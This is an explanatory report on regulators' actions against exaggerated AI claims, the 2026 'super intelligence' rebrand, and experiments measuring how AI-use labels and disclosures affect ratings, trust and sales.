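A company that calls itself "Something.AI" is making a vague claim. Regulators have acted against more specific ones.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases against investment advisers over AI claims in March 2024. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data and could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". It made such claims in SEC filings, in a press release and on its website. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI and machine learning capabilities it described. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" in 2023 and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both claims false or misleading.

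Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. The SEC censured both firms and ordered them to stop, and neither admitted or denied the findings.

The SEC charged both firms without a special law on AI, using two sections of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) explains. Section 206(2) forbids practices that deceive clients, and the SEC does not have to prove that the adviser meant to deceive them. Section 206(4) covers practices that the SEC prohibits by rule, including the Marketing Rule, which bars advertisements with untrue statements of material fact.

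In June 2024, the SEC's staff explained how existing disclosure requirements for public companies could apply to AI, without creating new obligations. The staff would consider whether a company described its own current or planned uses of AI and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies also define what they mean by "AI", according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. A definition would make claims easier to check, because without one a company can call a simple statistical formula "AI" and argue that it has told the truth.

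The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices toward consumers. In February 2023 its staff warned advertisers not to exaggerate what an AI product can do, and not to claim without proof that it works better than a product without AI. They added that using an AI tool to develop a product does not make the product AI-powered. In September 2024 the FTC announced several cases, including one against DoNotPay, which sold a service it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. DoNotPay had a chatbot but overstated its ability, whereas Delphia had claimed AI capabilities that it lacked.

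These penalties may not have been large enough to deter anyone. Delphia's penalty comes to $45,000 for each year from 2019 to 2023. The SEC did not say how much business the claims brought in, but an adviser would not need many extra clients to earn that much. The damage to Delphia's reputation probably hurt the firm more than the penalty did.

### The Nate prosecution

Albert Saniger founded the shopping company Nate in about 2018. The company offered an app that would complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap, using AI to choose the size and fill in the address and payment details. Saniger told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention", except in unusual cases where the AI failed.

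According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), the actual automation rate was effectively zero. Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. In autumn 2021, as the holiday season approached, Saniger had his engineers write ordinary bots to handle some of the orders, although he had repeatedly said that Nate did not use bots.

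He raised more than $40 million from investors, partly because of these claims. In April 2025 the SEC filed a civil case against him, and prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The charges are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

If the allegations are true, Saniger exaggerated the automation to investors and hid the people doing the work. Artists who hide their use of AI do the opposite, since they want buyers to credit a person with the machine's work. Customers couldn't tell the difference, because their shoes arrived whether a person or software had entered the order. Automation mattered far more to investors, since a company that needs more staff for every extra order cannot grow as cheaply as a software company.

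The investors questioned Saniger about automation before they invested, and prosecutors say he gave them false answers. He also restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. Unraveling could not work here because the only proof was inside the company, controlled by the person who had the most to lose by showing it.

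A founder in this position also personally risks prison, whereas Delphia paid a civil penalty. In the first section's model, this makes L, the loss from exposure, very large for the person who decides what to claim, so even a small chance of exposure should deter a founder who weighs the risk soberly.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The SEC has been bringing fewer enforcement actions overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, counts 583 in the 2024 fiscal year, 456 in 2025 and 348 in the year to 30 September 2026, a 40% fall in two years. These totals do not separate out AI washing, but a company that sees them may well conclude that it is less likely to be caught.

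WilmerHale advises against that conclusion. The SEC's leaders have told their staff to do more, and the agency's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics will probably help it find irregularities sooner. Individuals also still risk being charged. The SEC (2026) reports that two-thirds of the cases it brought that year, excluding follow-ups to other proceedings, included charges against at least one person.

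David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, and that its main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information". Reuters named no company under examination. The agency is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. A company could get into trouble for telling investors too little as well as too much, for example by not disclosing a risk from its AI systems. In July the SEC created a post covering AI and examinations. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, took this as a possible sign of more cases under the Marketing Rule, which Delphia broke.

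### "AI" on the product

Customers can react to the word differently from investors. In early experiments, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) had people read descriptions of the same product with or without the words "artificial intelligence". In one experiment, those who read that a smart television used artificial intelligence said they were less likely to buy it. The researchers attributed the difference to lower emotional trust. The effect was larger for purchases people regard as risky, such as medical devices and financial services.

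This seems at odds with the behaviour of Delphia and Global Predictions, which sold financial services and advertised AI heavily. Both firms evidently expected the word to attract clients. They may have been wrong, since the SEC's findings concern what they claimed, not whether the claims attracted clients. Or they may have been aiming at a minority who like new technology and choose an online adviser for that reason. Interest can fall on average across all consumers while rising among the people a firm wants to reach.

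The experiments also measured what people said they would buy, and for GM food such answers greatly overstated a label's effect on sales. A shopper comparing televisions looks at the price, size and picture, and may hardly notice two words in the description.

The result may also be different today. AI features were still new in many products in 2024, so someone who read a description without the words probably assumed the television had none. Buyers who now expect AI in most electronics would suspect it in both versions, so a newer experiment could find a smaller penalty even if attitudes toward AI had not improved.

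A manufacturer can often avoid the question by naming only the benefit, such as clearer speech in films. The labels on GM tomato purée named both the technology and the benefit, but "AI-powered" on its own gives customers a reason for unease without telling them what the product does better.

### Two audiences for one label

Together, these findings imply that a company can do best by telling investors, but not customers, about its AI. As an invented example, suppose a company earns a profit of 100 a year and investors value it at ten times its profit. Suppose also that mentioning AI to customers cuts profit by 10%, and that mentioning it to investors raises the multiple to 12.

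| Who hears about the AI | Yearly profit | Multiple | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Customers only | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Customers and investors | 90 | 12 | 1,080 |
| Investors only | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |

The company gains most when only investors hear about its AI, and it need not say anything false to anyone. If customers hear too, for instance because they read the financial news, the company still gains by mentioning AI unless the loss among customers reaches about 17% of profit. For a start-up that makes no profit and depends on investors' money, customers' dislike of AI matters little, which helps to explain why a company like Nate would make automation central to its story.

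Nobody observed both halves of this argument in the same company. The evidence about investors comes mostly from very small firms, and the evidence about customers comes from people answering questions. There is better direct evidence that companies adjust their vocabulary to the listener. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that when the American government adopted a new term for AI in autumn 2026, some AI companies said they would use it with the president and the government, while others did not expect it to spread beyond those settings. Similarly, some employees overstate their AI use to managers who want to see it.

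### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Lawler writes that political and business leaders also worried that public hostility to AI and to data centres would hold the industry back, and they wanted a name without the bad associations. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, began to call data centres "superintelligence factories".

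Some companies followed. Elon Musk agreed to rename SpaceX's AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI (Morris, 2026, *Elon Musk agrees to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). It had already had three names since February, and Lange (2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*) told shareholders to look at its finances before treating a fourth as good news.

This resembles the removal of ".com" after the crash of 2000, but firms dropped ".com" because investors had turned against internet companies. The order on "super intelligence" came before AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, so the fall cannot explain it. The government and the companies were responding to voters and to people living near data centres, and the new term still advertises the technology. It is too early to know whether the fall will lead small companies to drop "AI" from their names. If investors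 start to reward that, the ".com" case suggests the change could come quickly.

The closer comparison may be "bioengineered" on American food labels, a word that shoppers may not recognise. But almost everyone who hears "super intelligence" in a speech about data centres knows it means AI, so the new name is less likely to lose the old one's reputation. In a YouGov poll taken the week of the order, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

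The new name also makes honest labelling harder. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By that definition, a company that puts "SI" on an ordinary shopping app is overclaiming, even if the app contains AI. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December, after the 60 days had passed, Giella found that people were still confused about the term's meaning and that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

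## "AI-generated" labels on stories, images and advertisements

An "AI-generated" label on a story describes only how the story was made, whereas "AI-powered" on a television describes what the product does. Researchers can therefore give everyone the same text, tell half the readers that a person wrote it and the other half that ChatGPT did, and attribute any difference in ratings to the label. This comparison is cleaner than those for German knives and organic wines, which could really differ from competing products.

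### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

The most thorough evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In the first, each participant read one short poem by ChatGPT. Some were told that "a poet" had written it and others that ChatGPT had, and all rated how good, creative and enjoyable it was from one to seven. In most later experiments, participants read short stories by ChatGPT and rated how appealing they were. Stories presented as human-written were credited to a participant in an earlier study.

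Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when participants believed that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, with an effect size of d = 0.24. This means the label lowered the average rating by about a quarter of the usual spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings. A randomly chosen reader who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who believed AI was involved about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

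For the last experiment, Raj and colleagues took five stories that had won a writing magazine's competitions between 2018 and 2022, presumably all written by people without AI. Readers who thought AI had written these stories rated them 0.39 points lower, so clumsy machine writing does not explain the result.

In these comparisons, readers in the control group believed that a person had written the text, so the gap measures something close to the whole stigma (s in the first section's model).

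### Authenticity and effort

In eight of the experiments, participants also rated how authentic the writing seemed. Raj and colleagues used the answers to split the effect of the label:

total effect = (effect of the label on authenticity × effect of authenticity on the rating) + direct effect

The label's total effect on the rating was −0.327. Lower perceived authenticity accounted for −0.292 of this, or 89%. The direct effect of −0.034 was too small to distinguish from zero, so among readers who found a story equally authentic, it hardly mattered who they thought had written it. Each extra point of perceived authenticity went with a rating 0.611 points higher, so the label must have lowered perceived authenticity by about half a point.

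This method can't prove that authenticity is the cause. Participants gave both answers in one sitting, and someone who had decided to dislike a story could mark it down on every question. In several experiments, other answers accounted for the penalty just as well, such as how emotional the writing seemed or how well its author understood human feelings. Raj and colleagues favour authenticity because it accounted for the penalty every time they measured it, and because one simple cause could explain the penalty across many kinds of writing. Better evidence would come from making a story seem more authentic without changing its label, then checking whether its ratings rise.

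The strongest competing explanation for the penalty is perceived effort. In an experiment with stories about humans, animals and aliens, Raj and colleagues found that readers liked the AI's story slightly more than the person's after controlling for how much effort readers thought had gone into each. If perceived effort is the cause, makers could reduce the penalty by showing drafts or describing what they did, but none of the 16 experiments tested this.

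### Remedies that failed

The team tried many other things. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that they had tried to "break" the effect and failed.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person writing | No reliable change |
| Poem or prose; happy, sad or neutral | No reliable change |
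| Aliens, animals or robots as characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
| Judging coherence and quality, not artistry | No change |
| First reading an article about AI's abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, gender and backstory | Larger in one experiment, no change in two repeats |
| Presenting the AI as a person's tool | No smaller |

The exceptions seem to be due to chance. Each experiment tested several combinations, and about one test in 20 will reach significance when there is no real effect. Repeating the promising combinations was the right response, and the effects did not reappear.

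The last row matters most in practice. In the experiment with the prize-winning stories, readers who learned that a person had written the story using an AI model rated it 0.390 points lower than readers who thought a person had written it unaided. Readers who thought AI had written it alone rated it 0.393 points lower. A novelist who admits to some help from a chatbot would therefore lose about as much as one who admits to having it write the whole book, which gives light users a strong reason to say nothing. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a New York Times report that some romance novelists were using AI without telling their readers.

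But "using an AI model" is vague. Wang and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite a finding by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi that people distrusted news headlines with an AI label because they assumed that AI had done everything. A more exact disclosure might avoid this. Zhuoyan Li and colleagues studied the question in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), where people wrote essays or stories with different types of help from ChatGPT, and other people rated them with or without being told about that help. Readers gave lower marks when they learned that AI had generated content. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, a research review by a firm that studies how people use websites, cites this and similar studies as evidence that how AI was used matters, as well as whether it was used.

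The two findings are compatible if readers assume the worst when a label doesn't specify what the AI did. If so, a writer who used a chatbot only to check spelling is safer with the label "AI corrected the spelling" than with "made with AI".

### Pictures people like until they know

Experiments on written text mostly keep the content the same, but people who make pictures often use AI because the result looks better. The University of Oxford's *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* (2024) reported that people generally preferred AI-generated pictures of food to real photographs, especially when they did not know which were which. The researchers attributed this to features such as symmetry, glossiness and lighting.

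*Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) measured the effects of the picture and the label separately. In the study, 817 American participants judged professional-looking headshots. Some saw photographs and others saw AI versions of the same people, with or without a statement that AI had made the picture. The AI headshots scored higher for quality than the photographs, but the statement lowered the score. Someone who uses an AI headshot without disclosing it therefore gets the higher score and avoids the reduction.

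An AI label on a picture of food may affect how people expect the food to taste. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, describes work by Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and colleagues in the *British Food Journal*. Participants imagined buying food after seeing a picture of it. When the picture had an AI label, they thought it less authentic and believed less effort had gone into it. They also expected the food to taste worse and were less inclined to buy it. The gap was wider when the food carried a higher price premium, presumably because customers who pay extra expect extra care and an AI picture looks like a way to cut costs.

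The size of these effects is unclear, since Nordqvist gives no figures for it.

People may apply the same penalty without any label. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI and labelled as such, reports a test by Rachel Banawa of Nielsen Norman Group. Banawa showed 77 American adults six versions of a consulting firm's home page for ten seconds each. The pages differed only in the main image, which came from ChatGPT in three versions and from stock libraries in the other three. Participants were not told which images were AI-generated, and average ratings for trust and professionalism were statistically indistinguishable. However, participants who guessed that AI had made an image rated the whole site lower, even when the image was a real photograph of people.

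This finding is only suggestive. The firm did not report how many participants were suspicious or test whether the gap was significant. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already disliked a page may have explained their dislike by saying it looked like AI.

People now suspect images of being AI-generated almost at random. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data analysis by Das for the research group Epoch AI, found that American adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the rate was only 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If suspicion lowers trust, a photographer whose lighting looks a little too perfect can lose trust while someone who uses AI does not.

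### News and political arguments

The penalty is much harder to find when the writing is meant to inform or persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message in July 2024 in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody.

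The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The label did not significantly change that increase, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, which should have made any effect of the label easier to see.

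The experiment could still have missed a modest penalty for the AI label. Messages with the AI label persuaded people by 1.04 points less than those with the human label, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. A loss of 2.89 points would be nearly a third of the message's effect. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one. Both labels contained the word "expert", which may have made the AI seem more credible.

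The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label (0.11 points). The guesses of the third group, who saw no label, help to explain this. Of these participants, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. In the first section's model, q was therefore already at least 0.31, so the label could remove only part of the benefit of the doubt. With a chatbot, q is close to one, and the model predicts no penalty. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, a plain statement that a chatbot was AI changed none of their opinions of it.

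Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. The participants came from a panel that selects people by postal address, a better sample than the website volunteers most experiments use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report.

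| Question | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the article accurate? | 5 points | −0.163 |
| Are you interested in learning more? | 4 points | −0.096 |
| Would you support the policy? | 5 points | −0.022 (not significant) |
| Are you concerned about misinformation in online news? | 5 points | −0.014 (not significant) |

Readers trusted the article slightly less and were a little less interested in it, but their views on the policy did not change. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single article rarely shifts political convictions, whoever wrote it.

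Before the article, half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. The explanation reduced the label's damage to perceived accuracy by 0.160 points, although the researchers had expected it to increase the damage. This implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 points among those who had. Some of the stigma in 2024 may have come from surprise.

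News pictures show the same pattern. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults one article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. They varied whether the photograph had a credit and whether the AI image had a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed. Many participants could not remember where the picture came from, so a label that works in an experiment with one story on the screen may do very little on a busy page.

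### When to expect a penalty

The contrast between stories and policy articles suggests that people mind AI more in creative work. They read a poem partly to learn what another person felt, but an argument about drug imports is sound or unsound regardless of who made it. Nielsen Norman Group's review also supports this, citing an analysis by Lorena Licenji and Julian Hoxha of 47 studies on AI in news that found no consistent reaction from readers. Only ten of the studies isolated the effect of the disclosure, and their results were also inconsistent.

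Creative and practical work are hard to separate, though. Li and colleagues found the penalty for argumentative essays as well as stories. When Raj and colleagues asked readers to judge a story on its objective quality and coherence, the penalty stayed the same, so a practical frame of mind does not remove it. In a *Frontiers in Computer Science* experiment that Pipeline Mag describes, 276 people looked at product pages for a power bank or a perfume. The AI label lowered perceived authenticity for the power bank, the more practical product, but the drop was barely significant (p = 0.049). The effect was not significant for both products together.

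In that experiment, the AI label also made people slightly more willing to buy once the researchers accounted for lower authenticity. The researchers suggest that customers may give a company some credit for being open about using AI.

How much credit a maker gets may depend on why they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. Readers reacted better when the publisher said it had used AI to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave no reason. Even with the privacy explanation, trust remained lower than for a photograph. Readers seem to distinguish between using AI to protect others and using it to benefit the publisher.

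The evidence on familiarity with AI conflicts. Social Science Space (2026) reports that people who knew AI tools were more likely to see disclosure of AI visuals as a sign of transparency, and some found clearly labelled visuals more credible. In the 16 writing experiments, familiarity with AI made no consistent difference. The first finding concerns visuals for science communication, while the second concerns poems and stories, where knowing how the tool works may not reassure readers.

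When people judge advice, the label may matter less than the style. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that participants could tell the styles apart without labels, and that labels had limited effects. A maker who removes the label from advice that clearly sounds like AI won't gain much.

### Ratings and behaviour

Surveys suggest that AI images make shoppers less willing to buy. gen-ai.news' *AI-Generated Product Photos Are Putting Off Online Shoppers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that most American shoppers surveyed by the research firm Baymard felt less confident about buying when product photographs looked AI-generated. In a poll for the company Auros.ai, 44% of Australians said they were less likely to buy a product if they knew its advertising used AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers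 trust*. These answers may not predict what shoppers do, since surveys about GM food greatly overstated how much a label would affect sales.

A few studies have measured what people do. Nielsen Norman Group reports that in a real-money game run by Zoe Purcell and colleagues, players sent strangers just as much money after a message labelled as AI-assisted. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another story, and the AI label had no significant effect on their choice. But the label also had no clear effect on ratings in that experiment, except when the AI had a name and a face, so it was a poor test of whether behaviour follows opinion.

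The best evidence that people act on their dislike of AI pictures comes from Indian food delivery. The two largest platforms, Zomato and Swiggy, gave restaurants tools for generating pictures of dishes in late 2023. On 18 August 2024, Zomato banned such pictures after customers complained, and enforced the ban with detection software and the threat of removal. Swiggy continued to allow them. Dai, Li and Telang (2026), in *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes*, compared restaurants on the two platforms between March 2024 and February 2025. After the ban, orders on Zomato rose by 10.4% and revenue by 9.3% relative to Swiggy. Most of the increase came from customers who were new to the restaurant.

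Pictures seem to be part of the reason. The gap was largest when the comparison was with Swiggy restaurants whose pictures looked most like AI, and it largely disappeared for restaurants that used the same pictures on both platforms. The 10.4% overstates what the ban added to total sales because some customers moved from Swiggy to Zomato, and each order that moves both lowers Swiggy's count and raises Zomato's. If the platforms were the same size, moving 5% of Swiggy's orders to Zomato would produce a gap of about 10%. The ban also got a lot of press coverage, which may have won Zomato goodwill that a quiet label would not.

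Unlike someone reading a poem, a diner can compare a dish picture with the real food when it arrives, and can tell if the restaurant misled them. Distrust of AI dish pictures is partly a sensible worry that the meal won't look like the picture. Dai and colleagues found that restaurants with more AI-like pictures had lower customer ratings. The orders therefore show that people avoid pictures they think are inaccurate, but they are weaker evidence on whether people would avoid an accurate picture because AI made it.

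Online, makers seem to do best when nobody notices their use of AI. Exner and colleagues, cited by Dai and colleagues, found that AI-generated advertisements on one platform got more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look like AI. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that AI-assisted posts on the professional network LinkedIn got more engagement. It studied AI writing, not AI labels, and people who use AI may also be trying harder in other ways.

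Studies disagree about whether AI labels reduce engagement. Gamage and colleagues tested several label designs for social media in a study presented at the CHI 2025 conference. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, the design affected how much people trusted the label, but the presence of a label did not significantly change their reported engagement. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two newer studies in which engagement fell, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and one by Carney, Riveros and Tully. Even a small fall could discourage labelling by people who earn money from views, since they lose nothing by leaving the label off unless somebody finds out.

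### Whether the meaning is changing

To see whether the stigma is fading, researchers would need to ask the same question in the same way at different times. The 16 writing experiments come closest to this, and in them the penalty persisted from March 2023 to June 2024, even as the models improved a great deal. Raj described this period to Dolan as roughly two years, but the dates span 15 months.

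The series measures change only roughly because Raj and colleagues altered the experiments along the way. They switched from poems to stories, from "a poet" to "a participant in a prior study", and from "ChatGPT" to "an advanced AI model", and they replaced the rating questions. Those changes could hide a modest shift in attitudes but not a collapse in the penalty, so the series rules out the idea that people got used to AI writing in its first year or so.

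The stigma may even have grown at first. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the work, reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories, while later experiments with stories mostly found a penalty. But the early version may have missed a small effect, and one result is too little to show that attitudes hardened. Similarly, Raj and colleagues got different results from an experiment on stories than from their first one on poems. They thought the kind of text, a better model or the fading novelty of ChatGPT might explain the difference.

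Experiments published in 2026 still find a penalty for headshots and food pictures, but they can't extend the series because they used different materials and questions. The responses can also be older than the publication date. The food study's manuscript number suggests that the journal received it in August 2025 and that participants answered before then.

One result suggests that the label's stigma may weaken. About half of the people Wang and colleagues asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI, and a few sentences of explanation removed most of the label's effect on perceived accuracy. If surprise caused the effect, that surprise should have worn off since. But the result concerns a news article, and reading an explanation differs from two years of seeing AI-generated posts, some of them deceptive.

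Das's figures on detection show a firmer trend, though they measure how well people spot AI images, not how people feel about them. As visible flaws disappear, viewers have more reason to suspect that any picture is AI-generated. In the first section's model, this suspicion shrinks the measured penalty even if people dislike AI as much as before.

The design that Gallegos and colleagues used could distinguish fading dislike of AI from spreading suspicion of unlabelled work, because it includes a human label as well as no label. If dislike fades, the gap between readers' opinions of AI-labelled and human-labelled work should close. If suspicion spreads, that gap should stay open while their opinion of unlabelled work falls towards their opinion of AI-labelled work. The study's figures from July 2024, when 31% of readers already took an unlabelled message for AI, would make a good baseline.

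## Admitting to AI use at work

Admitting to AI use at work can damage a person's reputation as well as the rating of one piece of work, because colleagues and clients keep dealing with the same person. A reader who dislikes an AI-written story can simply forget who wrote it. In 2026, some employers complicated the decision to disclose by ranking staff by how much AI they used, while many other workers were keeping quiet about their use.

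### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The researchers varied whether a person or firm disclosed using AI for a task, such as writing a job application or estimating a tax refund, and measured trust. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports three of these drops.

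| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, for its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

In the grading experiment, students had less trust in a teacher who used AI than in one who used a teaching assistant, according to Glessmer's (2025) summary of the study on a blog about teaching. So they objected to more than the teacher handing over the work.

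Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. People expect a human to do the thinking and writing, and they learn from a disclosure that this did not happen. Breaking the rules also reduces trust much more than following them increases it, so a worker who discloses AI use loses more trust for having used it than they gain for being honest.

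Participants trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI system that did the same task alone, so dislike of machines cannot be the whole explanation. Schilke and Reimann think that when a person and an AI share a task, it is unclear who did what.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, the two researchers divided legitimacy into three parts. They asked people to write about their concerns, then ran an experiment in which participants read about someone who did or did not disclose AI use. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical, which was associated with lower perceived commitment, then lower authenticity, then lower trust. As with the authenticity ratings for stories, the order of these steps is uncertain. But if typicality matters, the loss of trust from disclosure should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

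Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, that a human had checked the result, or that AI was merely a tool. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann add that it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, or whether the audience already knew about the AI. A precise label may still reduce the loss of trust, which would be consistent with all of these results.

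More recent evidence supports that reading. In spring 2026 the software company Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to judge the same email summarising a business proposal. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, saying that the use of AI benefited the team reduced the stigma but did not remove it.

### Disclosure compared with exposure

Trust fell more when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance with a detector, than when the user disclosed it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that "being upfront may ultimately be a better policy".

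That advice is right only if exposure is likely enough. In the experiments, someone had exposed the AI user, but a worker deciding whether to disclose may never be exposed. People who disclosed nothing and were not exposed kept the most trust.

In the first section's model, staying silent is better for a person than disclosing as long as the chance of exposure is below (1 − q) ÷ (L/s), where L/s is how many times worse exposure is than disclosure. The table gives this limit for some made-up values of L/s.

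| Cost of exposure compared with disclosure | Nobody suspects AI (q = 0) | People think AI use 40% likely (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 40% |
| 2 times | 50% | 30% |
| 3 times | 33% | 20% |

Even if being found out does three times as much damage as admitting to AI use, a worker whom nobody suspects is better off staying silent unless the chance of being found out is above one in three.

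Someone who hides AI use repeatedly is more likely to be exposed at some point. If each document carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure passes 50% after 14 documents. Disclosing AI use to the same colleagues, by contrast, probably does most of its harm the first time. A freelancer who does one job for a client therefore has more reason to stay silent than an employee who will work with the same people for years.

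Freelancers also have a lot to lose by disclosing AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, notes that freelancers' future jobs depend on clients' public reviews and platform scores.

Office workers who hide their AI use are often unlikely to be caught. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), says employers may have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones. But colleagues sometimes notice. In the interviews for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), one worker found colleagues' AI text "really obvious" and teased them about it, while another said it was not easy to spot.

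Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers who make disclosure compulsory should enforce the rule with tools such as AI detectors. Glessmer calls detectors questionable, and a detector that wrongly accuses people of using AI would give them a reason to resent the rule. Some employers punish AI use more directly. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who broke the force's AI rules and used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. In such a workplace, people may lose their jobs for disclosing AI use, so a ban can encourage them to hide it even where colleagues do not mind AI.

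### How colleagues judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) tested whether people think less of AI users' ability and effort, in four experiments with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell colleagues which tool they had used.

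The second experiment showed that these fears were justified. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from another source such as a coworker, or not at all. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference across 384 versions of the description.

In the third experiment, participants acted as managers and chose between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it frequently preferred candidates who used it daily.

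In the fourth study, participants judged how well AI users suited different jobs. The penalty was clearest for manual work, such as taking notes by hand, and among participants who did not use AI. For digital work that suits AI, such as writing personalised emails, AI users seemed slightly better suited than non-users. An accountant who uses AI to draft routine emails may therefore lose less respect than one who uses it for work that clients expect an expert to do.

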